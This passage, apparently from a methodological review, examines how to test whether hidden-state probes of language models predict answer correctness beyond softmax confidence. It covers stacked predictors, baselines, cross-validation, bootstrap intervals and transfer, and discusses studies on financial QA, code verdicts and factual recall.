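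The confidence-only predictor has to be flexible enough to fit how accuracy varies with confidence, or the probe can seem to add information when it only corrects a poor fit. In the earlier example of 300 answers, accuracy was highest at middle confidence, and the probe's score was a reordering of the three confidence levels. A logistic regression on confidence captures only 0.005 of the 0.105 bits available, but with the probe's score as a second input it can fit all three levels exactly and capture the rest. The apparent gain of 0.100 bits comes entirely from the first regression's poor fit, and would be zero if the baseline estimated accuracy separately at each level.

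The choice of baseline can decide a study's outcome. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, the researchers decided in advance that a probe had to beat the best baseline without hidden states by 0.05 AUROC. The probe fell short against gradient-boosted trees on eleven text features, leading by 0.035 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.036 on the 8-billion-parameter one. It would have passed against a logistic regression on the same features, with leads of 0.059 and 0.071.

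### One score instead of thousands of numbers

Hewitt and colleagues joined the baseline and the hidden state into one vector and trained a probe on it. That worked because their baseline was a vector as long as the hidden state. Softmax confidence is a single number, and a predictor can easily fail to use it among thousands of other inputs.

Kirin found this problem in his own earlier results. He had combined 24,576 hidden-state numbers with a few surface features, then compressed them all with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of inputs that vary the most. If every input has the same variance, four surface features account for 0.016% of the total. In his data, the surface features kept 0.011% of the weight, and the combined probe scored like one without them. On his first set of new puzzles, hidden states scored 0.758 with or without the token log-probabilities.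 The reported gain of 0.243 over token confidence was therefore the hidden-state score minus token confidence's score of 0.515, which is the subtraction that conditional probing is supposed to replace.

The error can also hide a gain. On the second set, the hidden states alone scored only 0.002 above the surface features (log-probabilities and question features). If the surface features had been lost in compression again, the gain from adding hidden states would have looked like 0.002. This time Kirin compressed only the hidden states and added the surface features afterwards, and the gain was 0.053.

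Regularisation, which penalises large weights, can have a similar effect without compression. To use the confidence directly, the predictor needs one large weight. It can often approximate the same signal with many small weights on the hidden state, which incur a lower penalty, so it uses this noisier approximation instead.

Stacking avoids both problems by reducing the probe to one number before combining it with anything. The second stage is a small regression,

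$$\log\frac{\Pr(Y=1)}{\Pr(Y=0)} = a + f(S) + cP$$

where f is a flexible curve and c is the weight on the probe's score. Confidence is now one of two inputs instead of one of thousands.

The probe's scores must come from answers outside its training data. A probe can memorise its training labels, so a second stage fitted to its scores on those same answers would put all its weight on the probe and none on confidence, and would then do badly on new answers. The usual solution is nested cross-validation. One holds out a fifth of the data and splits the rest again, so that every answer in the rest gets a score from a probe trained on other answers. The second stage is trained on those scores and tested on the held-out fifth.

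*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* gives an example of a gain that was statistically significant but small. Gemma 3 27B revised 856 wrong answers, and the task was to predict which revisions would be right. A combination of behavioural measures, including the answer's log-probability and the model's stated confidence, had an AUROC of 0.475, while the probe's out-of-fold score had an AUROC of 0.614. The likelihood-ratio statistic for the probe was 9.5, which is significant at the 1% level. This statistic is twice the total improvement in log-likelihood, so the improvement was only about 0.008 bits per answer. The gain was much larger when the model had to correct wrong answers that the researchers supplied. The probe's AUROC was then between 0.81 and 0.86, while the behavioural measures stayed at or near chance.

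### A stacked test on financial questions

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran a stacked test on correctness itself. Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B calculated numbers, such as growth rates, from excerpts of company filings. The questions came from FinQA (about 6,100) and TAT-QA (1,138 shorter ones). A program marked an answer correct if it was within 2% of the reference answer, allowing for differences such as percentages versus decimals.

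The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state two thirds of the way through the layers, averaged over the reply's tokens. The baseline, the output combination, was a classifier trained on the same labels with four output scores as inputs: three versions of the log-probability, and P(True), the model's probability that its own answer is true. Wang tried three kinds of classifier for the baseline and kept the one with the highest AUROC, which favours the baseline. The last column below is the AUROC of the stacked predictor minus that of the output combination.

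| Dataset and model | Best log-probability | Output combination | Probe | Stacked | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen | 0.605 | 0.705 | 0.786 | 0.794 | +0.089 |
| FinQA, Llama | 0.705 | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.792 | +0.043 |
| FinQA, Gemma | 0.651 | 0.724 | 0.776 | 0.796 | +0.072 |
| TAT-QA, Qwen | 0.649 | 0.735 | 0.732 | 0.752 | +0.017 |
| TAT-QA, Llama | 0.654 | 0.758 | 0.751 | 0.781 | +0.023 |
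| TAT-QA, Gemma | 0.588 | 0.704 | 0.733 | 0.714 | +0.010 |

For Llama on FinQA, the probe scores only 0.015 higher than the output combination, but adding the probe to the output scores improves performance by 0.043. The usual comparison, which measures only the first difference, would have made the hidden states look nearly redundant.

On TAT-QA, the probe and the output combination are statistically indistinguishable for all three models. The gains from stacking are positive but small, and Wang gives no intervals for them, so they could be noise. Gemma's stacked predictor even scores below the probe alone. With unlimited data, the best combination would do at least as well as each of its parts, so the error in fitting the second stage must be about as large as the gains.

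Wang left out self-consistency, the share of eight resampled answers that agree with the original, because it takes too much computation for everyday use. For Llama, self-consistency scored 0.820 on FinQA and 0.839 on TAT-QA, higher than the stacked predictor on both. The stacked result for Llama therefore shows information beyond log-probabilities and P(True), but it does not show whether any of that information goes beyond self-consistency.

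The gains had some practical value. If reviewers can check only 20% of Qwen's FinQA answers, they catch 45% of the errors when they rank answers by the probe, compared with 38% using the output combination and 20% choosing at random. For Llama, they catch 38% with either the probe or the output combination. A probe trained on one dataset lost 0.07 to 0.16 AUROC when tested on the other, where it usually did worse than the output scores.

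### Comparing answers with the same confidence

Another way to hold confidence fixed is to group answers by it. If the probe adds no information, then among answers with exactly the same confidence, it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one half the time. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 within such a group is therefore direct evidence of added information, and this test doesn't depend on getting a second-stage regression right.

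In practice each group covers a range of confidence values, which can make AUROC within a group misleading. Suppose a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and takes every value from 0 to 1 equally often. Its AUROC is 0.83 over all answers, but only 0.68 among answers with confidence between 0.9 and 1. The confidence is still perfectly calibrated in that range, but it varies less, so it separates correct from incorrect answers less well.

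Suppose also that a probe has an AUROC of 0.75 and that its scores are unrelated to confidence among right answers and among wrong ones. Its AUROC is then 0.75 in any range of confidence. Confidence has an AUROC of 0.83 over all answers and 0.68 among confident ones, so the probe is 0.08 worse overall but 0.07 better among confident answers. The probe does add information, but the comparison reverses only because the second one is restricted to confident answers. An AUROC above 0.5 within a range isn't sufficient evidence of added information either, since a probe that merely copied confidence would score 0.68 among the confident answers.

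Wang's main result concerns a group of this kind. He starts from 2025 work by Simhi and colleagues, which he says showed that models can be wrong with high certainty even when they have the right knowledge, and that uncertainty scores fail on exactly those errors. Wang counted an answer as confident if all eight resamples agreed with it. On FinQA, 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

| Dataset and model | Answers (wrong) | Best output score | Output combination | Probe before the reply | Probe on the reply |
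|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen | 2,503 (1,137) | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| FinQA, Llama | 1,085 (329) | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| FinQA, Gemma | 2,141 (861) | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |
| TAT-QA, Qwen | 459 (74) | 0.629 | 0.642 | 0.592 | 0.687 |
| TAT-QA, Llama | 307 (44) | 0.587 | 0.617 | 0.613 | 0.708 |
| TAT-QA, Gemma | 434 (72) | 0.593 | 0.602 | 0.640 | 0.684 |

(The sample includes every wrong answer but only some of the right ones. Random sampling of the right ones does not bias the AUROC.)

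Among confident answers on FinQA, the probe leads the output combination by 0.109 to 0.161, with intervals that exclude zero, compared with 0.015 to 0.081 over all answers. Wang acknowledges that the output scores are bound to get worse when only confident answers are kept. The pattern across models supports this, because the probe's lead grew most where the smallest share of answers was kept. It grew by 0.039 for Qwen, where about 82% of answers were confident, by 0.057 for Gemma (72%) and by 0.146 for Llama (36%).

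The probe's AUROC within the group is better evidence than the growth of its lead. Every answer in the group has the same self-consistency, so self-consistency has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 there, while the probe scores about 0.70 to 0.77 on FinQA. So the probe adds information beyond the measured self-consistency. But eight samples measure self-consistency only coarsely. If the model would repeat an answer 90% of the time, all eight resamples still agree with it in 43% of cases. The group therefore mixes answers the model would always repeat with answers it would sometimes change, and the probe could be detecting that difference.

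Much of the probe's advantage on FinQA is present before the model starts its reply. A probe that reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt accounts for between 63% and 99% of the later probe's lead over the output combination. This earlier probe has no access to the reply, so it is probably detecting which questions the model tends to get wrong. Only comparing right and wrong answers to the same question could show how much of the remaining lead concerns the answer itself.

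On TAT-QA, the probe beats the best single output score by 0.06 to 0.12, but with only 44 to 74 wrong answers per model, two of the three intervals include zero.

### Errors from sampling and selection

Premise 4 is that the gap isn't an artefact of sampling or selection. Keeping all rows from one question on the same side of the split may not be enough to ensure this. TAT-QA's 1,138 questions are about only 278 documents. Wang found that splitting by question instead of by document inflated AUROC by up to 0.03, which is more than any of the stacked gains on TAT-QA.

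The effect isn't always visible in the main result. When the reasoning-failure study split its data by attempt, 97.6% of the test attempts shared a problem with the training data, but the probe's AUROC rose by only 0.003 on the smaller model and 0.008 on the larger one. A secondary result, the difference in how often the probe missed two kinds of error, rose from 0.037 to 0.085 on the smaller model.

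Researchers should choose the probe's layer inside the training folds or fix it in advance. If 32 layers are equally good and their AUROC estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of the 32 will look about 0.04 better than it is. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is usually smaller, but it can still matter. Wang fixed the layer beforehand. In a later sweep, Llama's best layer on FinQA scored 0.013 higher than the fixed layer, and reporting it would have nearly doubled the probe's lead over the output combination.

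A paired bootstrap can give a 95% confidence interval for a gain in AUROC. It resamples the test answers with replacement a few thousand times and computes both predictors' AUROCs on each sample. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Pairing matters because the predictors often misrank the same answers, which makes their AUROCs correlated. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.02 and their correlation is 0.8, the difference has a standard error of 0.013, compared with 0.028 if they were independent. Wang's bootstrap resamples whole documents because answers about the same table tend to be wrong together, and resampling single answers would make the interval too narrow.

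Such an interval reflects the choice of test questions but not random variation in training. In the reasoning-failure study, reordering the rows of the same training data moved one baseline's AUROC by about 0.01. A gain of 0.02 from a single training run is therefore weak evidence, even with a narrow interval, and the whole procedure is worth repeating with different folds and seeds.

The DeLong test, a standard formula for comparing two AUROCs on the same data, is poorly suited to deciding whether the probe adds information. It assumes that the difference between the AUROCs is roughly normally distributed. But the predictor without the probe is a special case of the predictor with it, so if the probe adds nothing, its estimated weight is close to zero, the two rankings are nearly identical, and the normal approximation fails. On the data used for fitting, the test then tends to reject too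 rarely and miss real gains, which is one reason Pepe and colleagues objected to such tests for nested models. A likelihood-ratio test on the probe's weight is a direct test of whether the probe adds information. The DeLong test is more defensible for comparing two already fixed predictors on separate test data.

### Shuffled labels, control tasks and untrained networks

Training a probe on randomly shuffled labels is a common check for leaks. The probe's AUROC on new answers should be about 0.5, as Wang found. But when Kirin used probes trained on shuffled labels to pick the best of several candidate answers, they scored between 0.33 and 0.42, above the 0.28 expected by chance. He does not know why, and each score came from a single shuffle. Repeating the shuffle hundreds of times would show how much such scores vary by chance.

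Shuffling the correctness labels breaks their link with both confidence and the probe's scores, so it only tests whether either one predicts correctness. To test whether the probe adds information beyond confidence, one should instead shuffle the probe's scores among answers with nearly the same confidence and refit the second stage each time. If the gain from the real scores is larger than almost all the gains from shuffled scores, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

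Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which give each word a fixed random label, measure how much a probe can memorise. Assigning random labels to questions would be pointless when testing a correctness probe, because a proper split puts no question in both the training and test sets. The method is more useful for things that recur across the split, such as companies, topics or question templates. If a probe can learn a random label for each company and predict it on new documents, it may also be predicting correctness from the model's error rate on each company.

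As a different kind of control, Wang trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, using 800 FinQA questions, and it reached an AUROC of 0.625. The best log-probability score from the trained Qwen3-8B reached 0.605 on the full dataset. The samples differ, so the comparison is only rough, but a probe on an untrained network appears to match or beat softmax confidence on AUROC. An untrained network's hidden states are a random transformation of the words, and a probe can still pick out surface features from them. Probes on the trained models' input vectors, before any layer had processed them, gave similar AUROCs of about 0.62 to 0.67.

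Wang therefore compares his probes' scores with 0.63 instead of 0.5. This baseline is uncertain, because more training data would probably raise it and splitting by document would probably lower it. It also applies to all answers, whereas his main result concerns confident ones. But selecting confident answers doesn't necessarily weaken surface features as much as it weakens confidence scores. If an untrained network also scored 0.625 on confident answers, the probes on FinQA would score 0.08 to 0.14 higher than it, and part of their advantage over the output scores would come from the visible text.

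### Adding a probe to the visible text

In the reasoning-failure study, adding the probe's score to the eleven text features raised AUROC by 0.037 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.041 on the 8-billion one, with intervals that exclude zero. The probe alone had beaten the text features by 0.035 and 0.036, so adding the text features to the probe gains only about 0.002 and 0.004. The hidden states appear to contain nearly all the information about correctness that the text features do, and a little more.

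The text features are fairly crude. They mostly count kinds of sentences and measure their length, and a language model might find more in the same text. On the other hand, a fault in the data extraction made the probe read the final step's hidden state too early in about half the attempts, which may have lowered its score. The gain of 0.04 is also over a text baseline, not softmax confidence, so it doesn't answer the original question.

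The average gain also doesn't show which errors the probe detects. The study reran the model from many points in each wrong solution to see whether it could still reach the right answer. At the end of the larger model's wrong solutions, the probe put the chance of being right at 50% or more for 47% of the solutions that another attempt could still have fixed, and for 81% of those that a single step had made unrecoverable. A second probe, trained differently on the same hidden states, ranked these two kinds of error in the opposite order. The errors a probe misses therefore depend on its training as well as on the hidden states.

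Wang's probe had its largest advantages over the output combination on sign errors and calculation errors. Among confident wrong answers on FinQA, the probe detected sign errors with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.81, compared with 0.47 to 0.61 for the output combination. For calculation errors, where the model had the right inputs but used the wrong operation or made an arithmetic mistake, the probe scored 0.70 to 0.74 and the output combination 0.50 to 0.56. The probe's lead was smaller when the model had picked the wrong figures from the table. The output combination scored 0.57 to 0.69 on those errors, better than on the other two types.

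### Between a floor and a ceiling

A gain of 0.04 is hard to interpret without knowing how much was possible. The floor and ceiling that Garg proposes provide a scale. For a stacked test, one divides the gain by the distance between them:

$$U = \frac{A(S,P) - A(S)}{A_{\max} - A(S)}$$

where A is the measure of performance. Garg uses explained variance or accuracy, but the same arithmetic works for AUROC.

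On FinQA, Wang's stacked gains close 30% of the gap between the output combination's AUROC and a perfect 1 for Qwen, 17% for Llama and 26% for Gemma. Llama's better baseline therefore doesn't fully explain its smaller gain. A ceiling of 1 is too high, because Wang estimates that 4% to 6% of the labels are wrong. If that limits even a perfect predictor to about 0.95, the shares rise to 36%, 21% and 32%.

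Without this step, conditional probing can mislead when two datasets differ in how predictable the target is. In Garg's experiment with small networks, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 when the data became noisier. The distance between floor and ceiling also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the networks recovered about 95% of it both times.

Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier matters most when the text gives the label away. Garg reanalysed a well-known study of whether models represent the truth of statements. On statements such as "fifty-one is larger than forty-two", a classifier that saw only short sequences of letters and words was 97% to 99% accurate, so a probe's success there is weak evidence about the model. When the classifier trained on statements about numbers was applied to statements about Spanish translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, while the original study's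 probes reached 97%. For probes that detect a user's age, gender, education or income level, the text classifier reached 92% to 98% and the probes 94% to 98%.

Garg recommends choosing the floor before looking at the probe's scores. Where several floors are reasonable, Garg recommends reporting a series in which each floor includes everything in the one before it. For correctness, the series could start with softmax confidence, then add the other output scores, the features of the question and finally the full text.

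### The order of the tests

1. Decide in advance which confidence scores to use, what kind of predictor to allow and how large a gain would matter.
2. Check the labels for errors that depend on length or format, then split the data by the largest unit that answers share, such as a document.
3. Choose the layer and the penalty on the probe's weights inside the training folds, and get an out-of-fold score for every answer.
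4. Fit a flexible predictor on softmax confidence, add the probe's score, and report the change in log loss and AUROC on new answers, with paired intervals that respect the grouping.
5. Repeat step 4 with larger baselines. First add the other output scores, then question features or another model's hidden states, then a strong classifier that reads the text.
6. Sample several answers per question and check whether the probe ranks the right ones above the wrong ones.

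| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| The interval includes both zero and a gain large enough to matter | None yet; the test needs more data, especially more wrong answers |
| The interval rules out a gain large enough to matter, even over softmax confidence | This kind of predictor finds little in the hidden states beyond that score |
| The probe adds to softmax confidence but not to all the output scores together | Softmax confidence was a poor summary of the output |
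| It adds to the output scores but not once the baseline includes the question | The hidden states reflect the question's difficulty better than the output scores do |
| It adds to those but not to the text classifier | The signal is available to anyone who reads the answer |
| It adds to every baseline and also ranks answers to the same question | The hidden states hold usable information about this answer that the output scores and the text classifier miss |

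Wang's FinQA results show a gain over log-probabilities and P(True), but he did not test a text classifier. Kirin's first set of puzzles comes closest to the last row. On that set, the probe ranked right answers above wrong answers to the same puzzle more often than his fine-tuned text model, DeBERTa, did. The difference was 0.096 (interval 0.029 to 0.163). However, he treats that comparison as descriptive, and his 57 held-out pairs were too few to confirm it.

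## What a confirmed gain leaves unproved

A probe that beats every baseline, including a strong text classifier, and ranks right answers above wrong ones to the same question would establish the weak reading, that some function of the hidden states predicts correctness better than softmax confidence does. But the model might not use the signal, and the signal might reflect something other than truth. The probe might also fail on other tasks or not help produce better answers.

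### Whether the model uses the signal

A probe's success shows a correlation between hidden states and correctness labels. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, u and v, and the later layers choose the answer from u alone and multiply v by zero. If v tends to be high for questions about famous people, and the model answers those questions correctly more often, a probe can use v to predict correctness. The probe then adds information beyond softmax confidence, even though changing v would not change the model's output. Real networks rarely discard a number completely, but they may give it too little weight to affect the answer.

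To test for use, researchers have to change the hidden state and see what happens to the output. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the smallest change that moves the hidden state h to position t along the probe's direction gives

$$h' = h + (t - \hat{w}^{\top} h)\,\hat{w}$$

The remaining layers then run on h′ instead of h. If the model uses the signal as a warning, lowering t should make it refuse, recheck its work or change its answer more often. This effect should be larger than the effect of an equally large push in a random direction, since any big enough push disrupts a network. The new state h′ should also be one that the model reaches without intervention. Even then, an intervention can work through pathways that the model does not normally use, as *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) points out.

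Some evidence suggests that models use a related signal. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that when a model replied "I don't know" without being told it could, its hidden state at the end of the question lay at the low extreme of their correctness direction. This is only another correlation, but they also cite an intervention by Ferrando and colleagues. Pushing hidden states along directions that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones made a model refuse questions or invent answers. Familiarity therefore seems to affect whether models answer. A correctness probe may detect familiarity or something else that correlates with it.

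Information can also be easy to read from a hidden state and still not reach the output. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave small models prompts that assigned one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, with filler text after each, and then asked for KEY1. When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong word after 256 tokens of filler, a linear probe on its final hidden state recovered the right word 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. They define the unused information as

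$$I(V; H) - I(V; \hat{Y})$$

where V is the right word, H the hidden state and Ŷ the word the model chose. The right word is in the prompt, so an injective model's hidden state contains it in Shannon's sense anyway. The probe's success shows that a linear reader can extract it too.

This probe recovered the right word and did not predict correctness, though it could be turned into an error detector by checking whether its word matches the model's answer. With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the KEY1 line near the question raised the model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400, so the model could report the word when it was nearby. But repeating the line changed the prompt, not the hidden state directly, so the result does not show that strengthening the probed signal would have worked.

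Conversely, a part of the hidden state can control the answer without revealing whether the answer is right. Campos and colleagues had two models write programs and then judge each one with a single "Yes" or "No". At each of several layers, they searched for six directions in the hidden state that determine this verdict. They tested the directions by copying the state's position along them from one program's run into another's and checking whether the second run then gave the first run's verdict.

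An intervention that changes a model's answers does not by itself show that the model represents their correctness at the layer where the intervention works. At the layers of gpt-oss-20b where the copying worked 91% to 95% of the time, a score based on the six directions predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58 on new programming languages. Random directions did equally well. The score did better, at 0.56 to 0.68, at two earlier layers where the copying worked only 54% to 64% of the time. On Qwen3-Coder-30B, however, the directions that controlled the verdict also helped to predict whether it was right.

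### Attempts to get better answers

Kirin tried to improve his looped model's answers in four ways, and none of them worked.

- **Steering.** He added a direction to the hidden states during generation and tried seven ways of choosing it, including the probe's weights and the average difference between successful and unsuccessful answers. The method did change the output, with effects that grew with its strength and lasted about 32 tokens, but no direction consistently raised success. One that he had trained by reinforcement learning earned more reward in training, then did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks.
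- **Branching.** He perturbed the computation partway through and let the altered copies continue. On four tasks, they found a correct answer in 61% of cases, compared with 75% for the same number of ordinary samples.
- **Extra computation.** The model solved 38% of the questions with one loop through its layers and 84% with two. A probe that chose which questions got more loops never clearly beat random assignment, on 50 held-out questions.
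- **Light training.** He trained a small add-on to the model so that a fixed direction would accompany correct answers. Adding the direction then changed success by 0.8 percentage points, with an interval from −3.6 to 5.0. The add-on itself lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by 9.4 points.

These failures do not show that the model doesn't use the signal. The tests were small, and the steering directions came from earlier work on the model, not from the probe that predicted correctness before the model answered. A probe's direction can also differ from the direction the model uses, because logistic regression gives weight to anything that correlates with the label. Kirin mentions that Sun and colleagues (2026) improved results on long problems by steering with a different method.

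More basically, a model could use an estimate of its own success and still not answer better when someone raises that estimate. Raising it might only make the model stop reasoning sooner. Lowering the estimate and counting refusals, rechecks and changed answers would be a better test of whether the model uses the estimate than measuring accuracy.

The signal was more useful for choosing among outputs. When Kirin accepted only the top-ranked 70% of logic answers, accuracy was 92.6% with the probe and 88.4% with surface features alone. This probe used the text up to the final-answer line, and that text often already contained the conclusion. The probe on the first 48 tokens added nothing measurable once four answers were complete and the baseline included question features and the answers' agreement, length and log-probabilities.

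An early signal could still save computation by stopping bad attempts. Kirin started six answers to each of 180 hard puzzles and used a probe to keep two of them after 80 tokens. When the probe chose between those two, its choice was correct on 45.6% of the puzzles, compared with 40.6% when it chose among three finished answers. The interval for the difference runs from −2.2 to 12.2 points, which includes zero. But the early choices beat 95% of random ones, so they were probably better than chance.

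### Recall and truth

A language model can be wrong because it knows nothing about the subject or because it recalls a strong but misleading association. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. For example, a model that has often read about Barack Obama and Chicago may correctly complete a sentence about where he studied with "Chicago", and wrongly give the same answer for where he was born. If it recalls the same association both times, its hidden states may look much the same.

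To test this, Cheang and colleagues gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 unfinished sentences about facts in Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if this change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

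Existing detection methods separated LLaMA's unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but reached only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. Cheang and colleagues also trained models to refuse the questions the models got wrong and answer the rest. The trained models refused 82% of the questions with unassociated errors but only 33% of those with associated errors.

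A good overall AUROC can hide this weakness because each kind of error counts in proportion to how common it is. Associated errors are 16% of LLaMA's errors, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 on unassociated errors and 0.60 on associated ones would score 0.85 overall. Associated errors are more common for popular subjects, where they make up 14% of all answers and unassociated errors make up 34%. People probably ask about popular subjects more often, so such a detector may do worse in practice than on a benchmark made up mostly of obscure subjects.

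Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because of how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They counted an error as associated if it depended on the subject's name more than the average correct answer does, so associated errors had to resemble correct answers in that dependence. They acknowledge this and report other measurements that they did not use for sorting. For example, the hidden states at the subject's name were about equally large for correct answers and associated errors, and up to 5% smaller for unassociated errors. This gives their account some support, but subjects with strong associations may have such hidden states anyway.

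Several results that look like evidence of a truth signal also fit this account. The highest-scoring right answers on the correctness direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892 instead of 1882. A direction that measured how much the model knows about a person would produce the same pattern. Models also differ in what they can recall, which could explain why each model's own hidden states had a small advantage on factual questions.

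Recall cannot easily explain all of these results, however. Wang's probes detected sign and calculation errors in financial answers that the models gave consistently, and such errors have little to do with remembering facts. Cho and colleagues' probes separated true answers from popular misconceptions, which should also have strong associations, although the researchers had supplied those answers. Hidden states therefore probably contain several signals that predict correctness on different questions. A probe can use any of them to add information to confidence without representing truth in general.

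### Detecting an error without predicting its effect

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether a probe that detects an error in a model's context can also predict a wrong final answer. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and inserted wrong intermediate results into some of the solutions, for instance by multiplying a result by ten or adding instead of multiplying. They trained probes to tell the corrupted contexts from the clean ones and had the models finish the problems.

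In tests on four models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, probes detected inserted errors with AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.997, while the best score based on output probabilities reached 0.57 to 0.69. But the same probes predicted which errors would make the final answer wrong with AUROCs of only 0.47 to 0.53.

Much of the detection may depend on the visible numbers. A probe on the average of the input vectors, before any layer had processed them, already reached an AUROC of about 0.91, and that average reflects only which tokens are in the text. But probes trained on four kinds of error detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91 in every case, so they did not depend on features specific to one kind.

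The result does not show that the hidden states lack information about failure. Goel and colleagues trained their probes to give every corrupted context a high score, not to predict failure, so there was no reason for the small differences among those scores to track the final answer. A probe trained on the final outcomes could do much better.

The definition of failure is also narrow. A corrupted problem counts as a failure only if the model got the final answer wrong after the corruption and right without it, so problems the model got wrong both times count as non-failures. Without extended reasoning, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, so most of the non-failures were probably wrong answers too. A probe could therefore have an AUROC near 0.5 on this label and still predict ordinary correctness.

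Goel and colleagues also tried to repair answers with the probe. In 65 corrupted problems where it detected an error, they had Qwen2.5-3B redo the previous step, which fixed 21 final answers and broke 16. Sampling four continuations and keeping the one with the lowest error score fixed 4 and broke 1. With Llama-3.1-8B, the second method fixed 4 and broke none. Keeping one of the four continuations at random would show how much of this small gain came from the probe rather than from trying again.

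### Probes on new tasks

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their correctness direction on TriviaQA and tested it on other datasets without retraining. They did the same with a classifier that used an unrelated model's embedding of the question. The table shows the range of AUROCs across their six models.

| Test questions | Correctness direction | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
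| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text classifier did better on TriviaQA for five of the six models, but the direction transferred better to people, cities and simple arithmetic for all six. The direction transferred poorly to the word problems in GSM8K, even though sums such as 5 plus 2 gave some of the best results. The probe reads the hidden state before the model starts to answer, so success on a word problem may depend on steps the model has not yet taken.

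A probe's threshold may not transfer to a new task even when its ranking of answers does. On the city questions, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.842 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but a classifier using the trivia threshold was only 51.5% accurate, compared with 76.2% for one trained on city questions. Anyone using the direction to reject answers would therefore still need some labelled answers from the new task.

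Campos and colleagues compared probes with confidence on new programming languages and new benchmarks. The AUROCs below measure how well each method predicts whether the model's verdict on its own program was right. Confidence is the probability the model gave to that verdict. The language tests use the same problems in Python, C++ and Java. LiveCodeBench contains programming puzzles, and BigCodeBench practical tasks that use software libraries.

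| Training and test data | Qwen3-Coder, confidence | Qwen3-Coder, probe | gpt-oss, confidence | gpt-oss, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 0.644 | 0.761 | 0.542 | 0.774 |
| New language | 0.643 | 0.668 | 0.536 | 0.668 |
| LiveCodeBench only | 0.672 | 0.699 | 0.569 | 0.829 |
| LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 0.552 | 0.480 | 0.598 | 0.478 |
| BigCodeBench only | 0.555 | 0.639 | 0.597 | 0.507 |
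| BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | 0.669 | 0.516 | 0.544 | 0.476 |

The probe's lead over confidence fell from 0.117 to 0.025 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.232 to 0.132 for gpt-oss when the language changed. When the benchmark changed, confidence did better than the probe in every case. Wang's probes also lost accuracy from one set of financial questions to another.

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe restricted to the six directions that controlled the verdict kept an AUROC of 0.728 on new languages. Averaged over pairs of languages, it beat the best method that did not use those directions by 0.042 ± 0.021. Probes on random sets of six directions scored 0.48 to 0.61, so the small number of directions does not explain the advantage. The method had no such advantage for gpt-oss, or for predicting whether the program itself was correct.

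Predictions of program correctness carried over better between benchmarks, but mostly because the probes detected which problems the models tend to fail. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on the hidden state before the model had written any code reached 0.891, about the same as a probe on the hidden state while the model judged the finished program (0.886). On new languages, every method was poor at ranking programs written for the same problem, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.64. A probe can therefore transfer well by detecting question difficulty, so successful transfer alone is not evidence that it detects errors in particular answers.

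A probe's gain on its original task still counts if the probe fails on a different task. Suppose one number in the hidden state predicts correctness on trivia and a different one predicts it on word problems. A probe trained on trivia would then be at chance on word problems, although the hidden states contain a signal for both tasks. The same would happen if the probe had learned only which trivia topics the model is bad at, but it would still have added information about the trivia answers.

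Training a new probe on the second task helps show whether the signal is missing or lies in a different direction. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on GSM8K itself, accuracy rose from about 50% to 65–67%. These figures appear to give right and wrong answers equal weight, because Llama 3.1 8B solved only 13% of the problems and always predicting failure would otherwise be 87% accurate. The hidden states therefore contain some information about success on word problems that the trivia direction did not capture. However, the new probe may just detect hard problems, so its success does not show that the model represents correctness differently for trivia and mathematics.
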